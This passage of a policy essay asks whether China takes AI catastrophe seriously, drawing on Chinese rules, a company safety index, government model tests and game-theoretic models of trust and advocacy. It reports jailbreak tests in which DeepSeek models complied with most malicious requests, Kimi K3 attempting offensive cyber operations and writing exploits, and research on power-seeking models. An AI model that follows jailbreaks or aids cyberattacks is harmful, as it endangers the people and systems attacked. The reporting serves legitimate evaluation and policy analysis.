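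The amended Cybersecurity Law, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covers, goes further in principle. It commits the state to supporting AI research and improving ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight, but it puts no new duty on developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks but does not make them submit to an assessment before launch. The Chinese system is almost the reverse, since it requires an assessment before launch but does not make companies test for catastrophic risks. China could add those risks to the required tests. Until it does, the filing system is evidence that the government wants control over AI, but only slight evidence that it fears an accident.

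### Company grades on one scale

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the most useful comparison of companies. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi, the Beijing scientist who spoke on Senator Sanders's panel, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The overall score is on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Base | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
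|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned, based in UK | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | D- (0.88) | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
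| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, so the experts found Chinese companies less careful overall. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice as large as the gap between the two national averages. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI. They also scored higher than Meta on current harms, a category that includes safety benchmark results and user privacy. An American who thinks Chinese companies are too careless to be trusted with powerful AI has at least as much reason to worry about xAI.

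The clearest national difference is in published safety policies. All five American-owned companies have a framework explaining how they handle severe risks, and none of the three Chinese companies has published one. Z.ai appears to have broken a promise to do so. According to SCSP, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, but the index still showed none from Z.ai in mid-2026. Mistral, a French signatory, has not published a full one either.

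In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments to maintain safety teams and test their models. SCSP relays a report that DeepSeek tests its models for severe risks without publishing the results. Such tests might make the models safer, but unpublished results cannot reassure rivals. If the report is true, the index underrates DeepSeek's caution, because the grades depend largely on public documents and company disclosures, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains. Z.ai answered a survey that let companies supply more information, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all got an F for risk assessment, the part of the index that covers testing for dangerous abilities.

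The experts attributed the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. They criticised the companies for "complete passivity" in leaving existential risk to the government. The criticism is fair, but it also implies that Chinese companies would probably follow stricter rules if Beijing issued them.

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped the hardest kind of promise to keep, a pledge to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. Some of them cited their competitors. If refusing to pause alone is proof of recklessness, these American companies are reckless too. Zhipu made a similar pledge when it signed the Seoul commitments, under which a company must not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds it has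 set. But Zhipu has published no framework, so outsiders do not know its thresholds.

### Government tests and the release of open models

Tests of the models provide stronger support for the recklessness claim. In September 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, tested models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win customers, and its announcement also called DeepSeek's models worse on performance and cost. But it is hard to explain such a large difference by a biased choice of questions, and the result is consistent with Anthropic's earlier findings on R1.

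In 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations or attempting to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. Moonshot has since released the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Anyone can now run a copy that Moonshot cannot monitor or withdraw.

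The same tests showed that K3 was much less dangerous than the best American models. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its choice, while the most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the results show that K3's safeguards were weak but don't show how much better the American ones are.

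Releasing model weights is the Chinese practice hardest to reconcile with fear of catastrophe, because a release cannot be reversed. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers that openly release formidable models, and calls these systems a serious and growing threat to American security. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to release weights, since free models win users abroad, and Schaefer thinks Beijing sees a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. A company could also believe that its models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. That belief is not absurd for a model eight months behind the American frontier, which is where CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It becomes less reasonable as the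 models improve. Meta has also released powerful models openly, and in 2025 it asked the White House not to restrict the practice.

Some Chinese companies became more careful in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had set up a new safety department, and that Moonshot had curbed offensive hacking on Kimi. A staged release delays a company in a market where rivals launch models every few weeks, so it is some evidence that the company's caution is sincere. But GLM-5.3 still became free to download, and limits on Moonshot's own service would not affect copies of its K3 model that people had already downloaded.

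Companies also face growing outside pressure, though not all of it is compulsory. A Chinese state-affiliated research academy runs safety evaluations that companies can register for, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that expects to do badly can choose not to register.

### Scientists and soldiers

Some Chinese scientists worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found that, over six months, Chinese researchers published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety, a substantial share of them from 11 research groups. Some of the papers tested whether models sought power. Research takes years of people's careers, so it is a better sign of concern than signing a declaration, though researchers may also choose a subject because journals and funders like it.

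Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has gone furthest. Its July 2025 framework sets "yellow lines", early warnings that call for stronger safeguards, and "red lines", which mean suspending development or release. The laboratory tested a range of leading models and found that none had crossed a red line, though some had crossed yellow lines, for example on persuasion. These tests give outsiders something to check, unlike the December 2024 commitments. Nobody can know whether the laboratory would suspend its own work until one of its models crosses a red line, and it has no power to make companies stop.

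The China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together leading universities and research institutes, has a similar limitation. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its creation a pivotal moment but expect it to face substantial challenges at home. It mainly represents China in international discussions, whereas Britain's institute tests models. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The conference also released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which made detailed safety proposals but gave no clear means of carrying them out.

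The wider circle of policy advisers also worries about jobs. In *China is getting worried about AI &amp; jobs*, Sheehan describes small surveys that asked influential advisers to rank seven risks. Respondents ranked AI's effect on jobs sixth in 2024 and second in 2026. The groups were too small to represent Chinese opinion, but the change shows that the views of people close to policy can shift within two years.

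The Chinese military's public doctrine shows little sign of caution about AI. SCSP notes that China made the "intelligentization" of its forces a formal objective in 2019, and finds little evidence that anyone in the military favours restraint. Armies seldom argue publicly for fewer weapons, but this is still a real gap in the case that China takes AI risk seriously.

Some Americans quote a Chinese scientist to show that China cares about AI safety, or a Chinese general to show that it does not, but each speaks for only one part of the system. The scientists who worry most about catastrophe have far less authority than the officials in charge of security and industry, and both groups answer to the Party leadership.

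### How China answered the call to slow down

On the day TC260 published its framework, China's foreign ministry criticised the American debate. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, as Qi reports. He dismissed American warnings as scaremongering, even though TC260, another arm of the Chinese state, had included many of the same warnings in its framework. His remarks are easier to reconcile with the framework if he was objecting to what Amodei said about China, not to the idea that AI might escape control.

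Amodei's proposal contained much that China could object to, including tighter chip controls. Stan reported that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called the proposal hostile and pointed out that Amodei sought to widen the American lead while admitting he would eventually need China's cooperation. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia as saying that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

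China's rejection of terms that might have kept it permanently behind is weak evidence about how much it fears an accident. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China worries others may use "security" as a tool to restrict its technology. He also said that both countries were developing a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks.

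Still, the reaction is some evidence that Beijing did not badly want a slowdown, because it could have answered with terms of its own, such as a joint limit on training paired with an end to chip controls. Guo proposed no such terms, and neither did Chen in his essay. Some Chinese commentators doubted that anyone was serious. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst whom Qi quotes, predicted that "No company will actually slow down" because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept running, which is much the same as what American executives say about China.

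Good evidence therefore supports the claim that China will not slow down on its own, or on terms that keep it behind. Whether it would keep racing even if the United States accepted equal limits remains untested, because neither government has offered them. The claim that China ignores AI safety is false if it means that officials do not recognise the danger, but it is closer to the truth about some companies, which release models with weak safeguards and publish little about how they test them.

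Beijing may soon have to decide how to handle an AI model with powerful hacking abilities, and its decision would reveal more about its concern for safety than any of its documents. In June 2026 Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted that China would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses whether Xi would then license such models, restrict access to them or let companies release them freely. Holding a model back would mean giving up some of the foreign users that open models attract, so a government indifferent to safety would have less reason to do it. But such a government might still hold the model back to keep a hacking tool for its own spies. Letting outside experts test the model and publish their findings would be stronger evidence of concern for safety, because espionage would be a less likely motive.

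## Why claims about a rival's attitude to risk are hard to refute

Satellite photographs ended most of the argument about the missile gap in little more than a year. China has issued AI safety rules and frameworks since 2023, but Americans still disagree about whether it is reckless. Politics is part of the reason. Another is that published rules are much weaker evidence of a country's attitude to risk than photographs are of how many missiles it has.

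### A worked example

Suppose an observer sees a 50 percent chance that a rival has hundreds of missiles. Photographs of the likely sites then show almost none. If the rival had the missiles, it would have to have hidden nearly all of them, so the probability of such photographs would be only 0.02. If it did not have them, the probability would be 0.9. Bayes' rule, applied above to Chinese safety measures in the form of odds, gives:

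chance of hundreds of missiles = (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 2 percent

Now suppose the observer also sees a 50 percent chance that China is reckless about AI, and China publishes a safety framework. A careful government would publish one with probability 0.8. A reckless government might do so with probability 0.6, because the document costs little and looks good abroad:

chance of recklessness = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 43 percent

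The table repeats the calculation for observers who start with other beliefs.

| Belief in the claim beforehand | After the photographs | After the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 87% |
| 50% | 2% | 43% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 8% |

After seeing the photographs, even the observer who was nearly certain that the missiles existed thinks they probably don't. But after considering the framework, one observer is still nearly convinced that China is reckless and another that it isn't, though neither has reasoned badly.

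If each framework were independent of the others, about 13 would provide as much evidence as one set of photographs. But a reckless government that wanted to look responsible would probably publish all 13, so the later ones would add little to the first.

### Why the evidence is weak

Nobody can observe an attitude directly. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis treats a state's intentions as the ways it feels it will act in a wide range of future situations, and adds that the state itself may not know them. He compares the observer of a foreign government to someone looking with one eye, who can't tell a nearby golf ball from a distant basketball because both make the same image on the retina. A safety framework likewise looks the same whether its drafters feared accidents or wanted to impress foreigners.

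Attitudes to risk also vary by subject. In an exchange of letters about how to read Chinese statements, posted by ChinaMed (2026), one letter argues that Beijing's tolerance of risk has risen with its power, and cites clashes with its neighbours. A government that risks a collision at sea might still fear AI that nobody controls.

A state also contains many actors, and Jervis thinks governments tend to see their rivals as more centralised than they are and to mistake a foreign ministry's position for that of the whole government. In 1918 the Allies wrongly believed that Japan was ready to act in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly to the foreign minister, who was in a minority. Someone could make the same mistake by judging China only by its foreign ministry, which dismissed American warnings about AI in September 2026, or only by the standards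 committee that published similar warnings on the same day.

The claim that China would not slow down if the United States did is about a situation that has never occurred. To test it, the United States would have to slow down, which people who believe the claim oppose. By contrast, how many missiles the Soviet Union had did not depend on what Americans did.

The claim also has no date by which it could be proved wrong. If a Chinese company held back one model, a believer could still expect it to rush out the next.

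Finally, almost any evidence can be given a hostile reading. Chinese AI rules can be read as censorship, as the security minister's stress on political security suggests. But ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that he also named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that makes security flaws easier to find and exploit, a risk any government might fear. Pledges can be read as propaganda. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* finds some value in officials' speeches abroad, but only after allowing for deceptive rhetoric.

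Low spending on AI may reflect a shortage of chips. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis writes that even after a state has acted unexpectedly, it is often hard to tell whether observers misjudged its motives or its circumstances.

These readings are reasonable, and the first is largely true of China's chatbot rules, but it is a mistake to treat them as confirming recklessness. The British and Norwegians made this mistake in 1940, when they detected German ships at sea and took their course as proof that Germany was trying to break through the British blockade. The ships were on their way to invade Norway, and the early part of the route was the same for both plans. Pipes and his colleagues on Team B reasoned similarly when they attributed Soviet caution to weakness.

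### The dispute over whether rivals can know each other's intentions

Jervis thinks it can be rational to fit new facts to old beliefs. Nobody can interpret a fact without some theory, and a person who thinks a rival is aggressive has good reason to distrust its gestures. He points out that Winston Churchill fitted ambiguous news about Hitler to his beliefs just as Neville Chamberlain did, and Churchill was right. But Jervis thinks people usually change their minds too slowly, especially when contrary evidence arrives in small pieces that they can explain away one at a time. China's safety measures have appeared this way, a few each year.

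He also finds that governments more often imagine hostile plans than overlook real ones. They might still be wise not to correct for this, because trusting an enemy can do more harm than an unnecessary arms race. Advocates of caution used this argument during the missile gap debate. It is weaker for AI, because an unnecessary race could itself end in catastrophe if Amodei is right about the danger of losing control.

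*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines which evidence governments use to judge their rivals. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, covering British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. It tests one theory that observers look at costly actions, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, and another that they look at changes in military strength. The cases fit a third theory better, in which attention depends on the observer's beliefs and job. Leaders give great weight to vivid impressions, such as those from meeting a rival in person, while intelligence agencies rely on the weapons counts they routinely make.

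This makes the problem worse than the worked example implies, because the observer who starts at 90 percent in that example still revises the belief correctly. Yarhi-Milo expects some leaders not to revise theirs at all, and hawks to explain even a concession that requires sacrifice as a trick or a response to the rival's economic trouble. She did not try to judge which observers were right, so her findings do not show that the hawks were wrong.

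Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, is more pessimistic. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, published in International Security, he argues that great powers can never be confident that their rivals are peaceful. Only a few people know a state's plans, and they can lie about them. Its form of government and its behaviour are both poor guides to its intentions. Peaceful states fear looking weak, so they seldom disarm, and aggressive ones may act peacefully until they are ready. Even someone who knew a government's plans today could not know its successor's. In a later book, he argues that mistrust persisted even between supposed friends, such as Britain and the United States during their rapprochement.

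Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser disagree. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that states can reassure each other through costly signals if trustworthy states will take more risks for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Glaser, in GW Research (2011), writes that a state which returns cooperation when it could have armed itself shows that it is not driven by greed. He thinks the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons make such cooperation fairly safe for both the United States and China. Both men took part in a published reply to Rosato, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*

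Kydd's argument takes the form of a game, which Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain and test. Each player is either benign or hostile, and knows only its own type. The players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or compete, first over something fairly small and then over the main issue. On the main issue they can score these points:

| Player's type | Both cooperate | It exploits the other | Both compete | The other exploits it |
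|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hostile | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Both types lose equally from being exploited, but only the hostile player prefers exploiting the other to cooperating. A benign player will therefore risk more for cooperation. Let *t* be the chance each side gives the other of being benign, and let the first round be worth a fraction α of the second. If *t* is below one half, these scores imply that the first move can fully reveal a player's type when:

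2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

When each side gives the other a 20 percent chance of being benign, the first round must be worth between 40 and 67 percent of the main issue. If it is worth less, a hostile player will cooperate in order to cheat later, and if it is worth more, a benign player won't dare to cooperate. When the chance is 10 percent, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 percent. Kydd is right that a suitable first step always exists, but between very distrustful rivals the range is so narrow that they could easily miss it.

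When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, cooperation worked best as a signal at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted. But the players cooperated much less than the theory implied, and low initial trust made reassurance harder. Laboratory volunteers are an imperfect guide to how governments behave, but governments have more to lose from misplaced trust and so might be even warier.

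In AI, the equivalent of a hostile player is a government that would rather race ahead while its rival slows down. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September required too little of either side to reveal much about whether it is hostile in this sense. A complete pause would probably be too risky for either side to try first. An intermediate step, such as both countries allowing outside experts to test their most powerful models before release, would reveal more.

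Rosato's pessimism supports the recklessness claim less than it may seem to. He writes about plans to use force against a rival, whereas an AI accident could also hurt the country that caused it. If he is right that Americans can't know Chinese intentions, they might reasonably prepare for China to refuse to slow down, but they can't confidently predict that it would.

### Whether AI capabilities are any easier to measure

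AI capabilities are also hard to measure, which is a serious objection to this contrast. Estimates of the American lead vary widely:

- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper, puts it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.
- SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* uses an index of more than 50 tests. On that scale the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 that November. A later comparison put it at 5.
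- CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, mentioned above, was eight months.

Rankings also change quickly. ABC News reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, after American companies released new models.

These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things at different times. Anyone who doubts an estimate can check which models and tests it used and rerun the tests. Since China's best models are often free to download, Americans can examine them far more closely than they could a Soviet missile in 1960. Unreleased models are harder to assess, so someone determined to believe in a hidden Chinese lead could do so for a while.

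The dispute over distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is harder to settle. According to SCSP, Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, mostly to Alibaba. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a similar accusation against Moonshot. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (Reuters, 2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, warns that distillation could undercut American chip controls.

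In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report for the state-run *Global Times* that China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and distillation a common practice. American developers borrow too, building products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But using a model that its owner gives away is different from using fake accounts to copy one that its owner sells.

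Account records can help show whether Chinese companies distil American models. But no one has tested how good Chinese models would be without distillation, just as no one has tested whether China would slow down. SCSP concedes that test scores can't separate Chinese companies' own progress from what they gained by copying.

The objection is partly right, because some claims about capability are as hard to check as claims about attitude. But researchers could learn more about the effect of distillation by training two otherwise identical models, one with the outputs of American models and one without, whereas they can't run a comparable experiment on the Chinese government.

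### The opposite claim is just as hard to refute

The claim that China takes AI risk seriously is also hard to refute, because the evidence against it can be explained in ways consistent with it. Weak safeguards may be due to haste, the rejection of a slowdown may be due to its terms, and the lack of binding rules on loss of control may be due to a belief that the danger is distant.

With the invented numbers above, a weakly protected model might have an 80 percent chance of appearing if China were reckless and a 60 percent chance if it were careful. An observer who began 50 percent confident that China was careful would drop only to 43 percent after seeing the model, and would return to 50 percent after also seeing the safety framework.

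Jervis suggests that people should be suspicious when their beliefs all favour one policy but have no logical link to each other. Americans who wanted a ban on nuclear tests tended to think that fallout was very harmful, that more tests would bring little technical progress, and that a ban would promote peace. Opponents tended to disagree on all three points. Someone who wants strict AI rules and thinks China is cautious has reason to ask whether the first view shaped the second, and so does someone who opposes the rules and thinks China is reckless. Amodei fits neither pattern, since he wants a slowdown and expects Chinese developers to be careless.

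### Tests to set in advance

Jervis's remedy is to decide "before events occur" what would count for and against a belief. JISS, an Israeli think tank, likewise wants intelligence assessments to state what would disprove them. For the recklessness claim, both sides could agree now on tests like these:

| Event | Deadline | Against recklessness | For recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model matches the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos | Six months after testers confirm it | The developer holds it back and outside experts publish their tests | The developer releases the weights with weak safeguards |
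| Regulators revise the security assessment for chatbots | End of 2027 | They require tests for loss of control | They leave such tests out |
| The United States offers equal limits that both sides can check | Six months after the offer | China accepts, or proposes workable terms of its own | China refuses and proposes nothing |
| China's shortage of advanced chips ends | One year later | The government leaves the chips spread across the economy | It gathers them for a race to AGI |

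A good test distinguishes between explanations that existing evidence cannot separate. If China required tests of whether a model might escape control, the rule would be hard to dismiss as censorship, because such tests do little to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party. If China had plenty of chips, its spending would show whether its earlier low spending had been a choice. That would be better evidence of whether China wants to race than of how much it cares about safety, since a government can decline to race for purely economic reasons.

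Only the offer of equal limits would directly test whether China would slow down if the United States did. It would require the United States to be willing to slow down. A Chinese refusal would be weaker evidence of unwillingness to slow down if the offer kept chip controls that left China permanently behind.

China might learn of the tests and try to pass them for show. That is a reason to prefer tests that require large sacrifices to pass, and to have outsiders check the results.

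Deadlines allow inaction to count as evidence. Suppose an observer thinks China is equally likely to be careful or reckless. The observer also thinks the chance that Chinese regulators will require tests for loss of control by the end of 2027 is 50 percent if China is careful and 10 percent if it is reckless. The observer's belief that China is reckless should then fall from 50 to 17 percent if the requirement arrives in time, and rise to 64 percent if it does not.

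## How interested advocacy changes what both countries believe

Published rules and pledges reveal little about how much China fears an AI catastrophe, so American officials depend heavily on what other people tell them. Many of those people have a stake in what officials conclude. Economists have modelled what a listener can learn from such speakers, and their models help show what must go wrong for biased advocacy to leave people with false beliefs.

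### What a biased speaker can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse a sender who knows something a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender never reveals exactly what they know, only the range it falls in. The receiver can learn more when their interests are closer.

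An invented example shows why. It uses a standard form of preferences from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, in which each party's loss is the square of the gap between the action taken and the one it wanted. A contractor knows how dangerous a rival is on a scale from 0 to 100. An official, who thinks every level equally likely, wants defence spending to match the danger, while the contractor wants it 10 points higher. The official can't believe exact numbers, because the contractor would exaggerate them if she did. The most the contractor can credibly report is whether the danger is below or above 30. The official then spends 15 or 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the danger is exactly 30, the contractor wants spending of 40, which is equally far from both. It therefore prefers 15 when the danger is lower and 65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. If the contractor wanted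 spending at least 25 points higher than the official did, even this crude report would not be credible.

The official in this example allows for the bias and is never fooled, but she loses information. If the danger is 90, she spends only 65, because the contractor would have sent the same message if the danger were 35. Bias can therefore leave a country underprepared for a real threat.

A warning from a company that wants light regulation whatever China does is even less informative. Like the lobbyist in the earlier example, the company would give the same warning whether or not it was true, so an alert official would ignore it. The warning could change her mind only if she overlooked the company's interest or did not know about it. Robert O'Brien's 2022 letter on antitrust, for example, did not mention that a technology trade group had paid his firm.

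### When competing interests bring out the truth

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines whether rival lobbyists will expose each other when officials can verify what they are told, so that a lobbyist can hide a fact but not invent one. A sophisticated official who knows what a lobbyist wants may not need to hear from a rival, because she can treat silence as bad news. A company with a favourable study would have shown it to her. For an official who is less sophisticated or less well informed, competition is not generally enough. It works best when the lobbyists' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has a reason to reveal what the other hides.

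In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) consider a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the latter case, letting them rebut each other can bring out the whole truth.

### Nvidia, Anthropic and the export of chips

The dispute over selling advanced chips to China looks like a good case for competition between interested advocates. Transformer reports that Nvidia, which makes the chips, called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic wants tighter controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that if China built powerful AI first, it could overtake America economically and militarily.

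Their disagreement has produced useful information about the controls, and an official who heard both sides would understand the policy better than an official who heard only one. Anthropic, for example, gave the White House details of what Nvidia's H20 chip could do. David Sacks, who shared Nvidia's view, argued that controls give China a reason to make its own chips, which China is trying to do.

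She would learn much less about the rivalry itself, because both companies take it for granted. They differ over what winning means. Amodei worries about who builds powerful AI first, whereas Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. On whether China is reckless, Amodei says that Chinese projects will take risks that American companies avoid. Nvidia's Jensen Huang doesn't need to dispute this, because he thinks the risks are overblown whoever takes them. On these questions the companies resemble Krishna and Morgan's two experts who are biased in the same direction.

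Nvidia has a reason to question the rivalry, since officials who feared China less would let it sell more chips there. But a calmer rivalry might also weaken support for building American data centres, which also use its chips. The company may have judged that arguing for an American victory works better in Washington than questioning the rivalry.

Independent critics of the controls sometimes make the same choice. In a public debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, the technology strategist Paul Triolo said that the controls "will not lead to US dominance in AI", so at least part of his case accepted dominance as the measure of success. Yet Triolo also wrote The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which says the race will have no winners and warns that American policy could wreck progress towards a global framework for AI safety.

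### Ten reports from one source

An official who allows for each speaker's bias can still make a mistake by counting the same evidence several times. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival is reckless, and then hears a report that is 1.5 times likelier if the rival is reckless than if it is careful. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, which is a probability of 27 percent. Nine more speakers then repeat the report. If they only copied it, the right answer is still 27 percent. If the listener treats all ten reports as independent, the calculation becomes:

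odds = 0.25 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 14.4, or a probability of about 94 percent

Real speakers often add a little evidence of their own. If each of the nine had done enough checking to justify a factor of 1.05, the right answer would be 37 percent, still far below 94 percent.

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found in experiments that many people count related reports twice, which makes their beliefs swing too far. Subjects varied widely in how much they did this, and the complexity of the problem was an important cause. People in Washington have many opportunities to make the same error. Several companies cited DeepSeek's R1 model in their submissions for the 2025 AI Action Plan. Anthropic had tested R1 itself, but these submissions all referred to a single event, the release of R1. The groups that American Edge paid to warn about China even shared a funder.

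The error matters only if it changes what the listener does. Suppose American caution gains 3 if the rival is careful too, because both then avoid a disaster, and loses 1 if the rival is reckless and pulls ahead. Carrying on as before scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival is reckless, the expected value of caution is 3(1 − *p*) − *p*, which is positive when *p* is below 75 percent. The listener should choose caution at 27 percent, but will reject it because ten copies of one weak report have raised the estimate to 94 percent.

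With a gain *G* against a careful rival and a loss *L* against a reckless one, caution pays when *p* is below *G* / (*G* + *L*). Other payoffs make the error harmless:

| Caution against a careful rival | Caution against a reckless rival | Caution pays when *p* is | Choice at 27% | Choice at 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | below 75% | Caution | No caution |
| +20 | −1 | below 95% | Caution | Caution |
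| +1 | −5 | below 17% | No caution | No caution |
| +3 | +1 | anything | Caution | Caution |

In general, the repetition changes the choice only if *G* is between about 0.4 and 14 times *L*. In the last row, caution is the better choice whatever the rival is like. A law requiring American companies to check that their models don't escape control could belong in that row, since it would protect Americans from American accidents and, by the earlier estimate for a law like SB 53, might cause a delay of about eight days. A long one-sided pause could belong in the first or third row. Exaggerated beliefs about Chinese recklessness therefore do the most damage in decisions about slowing down and should matter much less for modest safety laws, though opponents have cited China in arguing against both.

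### *When the Chips Are Down* and the "dangerous fiction"

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is a documentary history of the race narrative in the technology industry. An article in Transformer, which Hashim edits, draws on the paper and presents statements by companies, investors and officials since 2017 alongside the contracts, appointments and policies that followed.

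An early example is a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest over AI with the space race. The race narrative has outlasted the policies it supported. It justified keeping chips from China under President Biden, on the theory that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, and later justified selling American technology as widely as possible under President Trump. One of Trump's AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

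This history shows who made the argument and who benefited, but not how much the argument changed officials' minds, because we don't know what they would have believed without it. The alarm of 2017 followed the publication of China's national AI plan, so at least some of it was a response to something China did. If the same narrative can support opposite policies, other causes must have decided which policy won. Transformer's funder has links with Anthropic, but the article criticises Anthropic's chief executive along with the others, which makes it more credible.

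Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in the chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to a passage that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. He calls the fiction dangerous because China could start racing in response to Americans who say it already is. He had made part of this case eight years earlier in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018), which treated the narrative as a risk separate from any actual race and warned that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety.

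"Fiction" is a fair word for Altman's Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", but too strong for the stated ambitions of several Chinese companies.

### How American warnings reach China

American lobbyists mostly address Washington, but people in Beijing can read what they write too. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* models what happens when a third party with extreme views sends a public message to two rivals. If each rival becomes more hawkish when it expects the other to be hawkish, a hawkish extremist can push both towards conflict and leave them worse off. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* gives the example of militants backed by Pakistan's intelligence service, who seemed to inflame relations with India when Pakistan's president wanted to improve them. The hawkish extremist has no such power if each rival becomes *less* hawkish when it expects the other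 to be hawkish.

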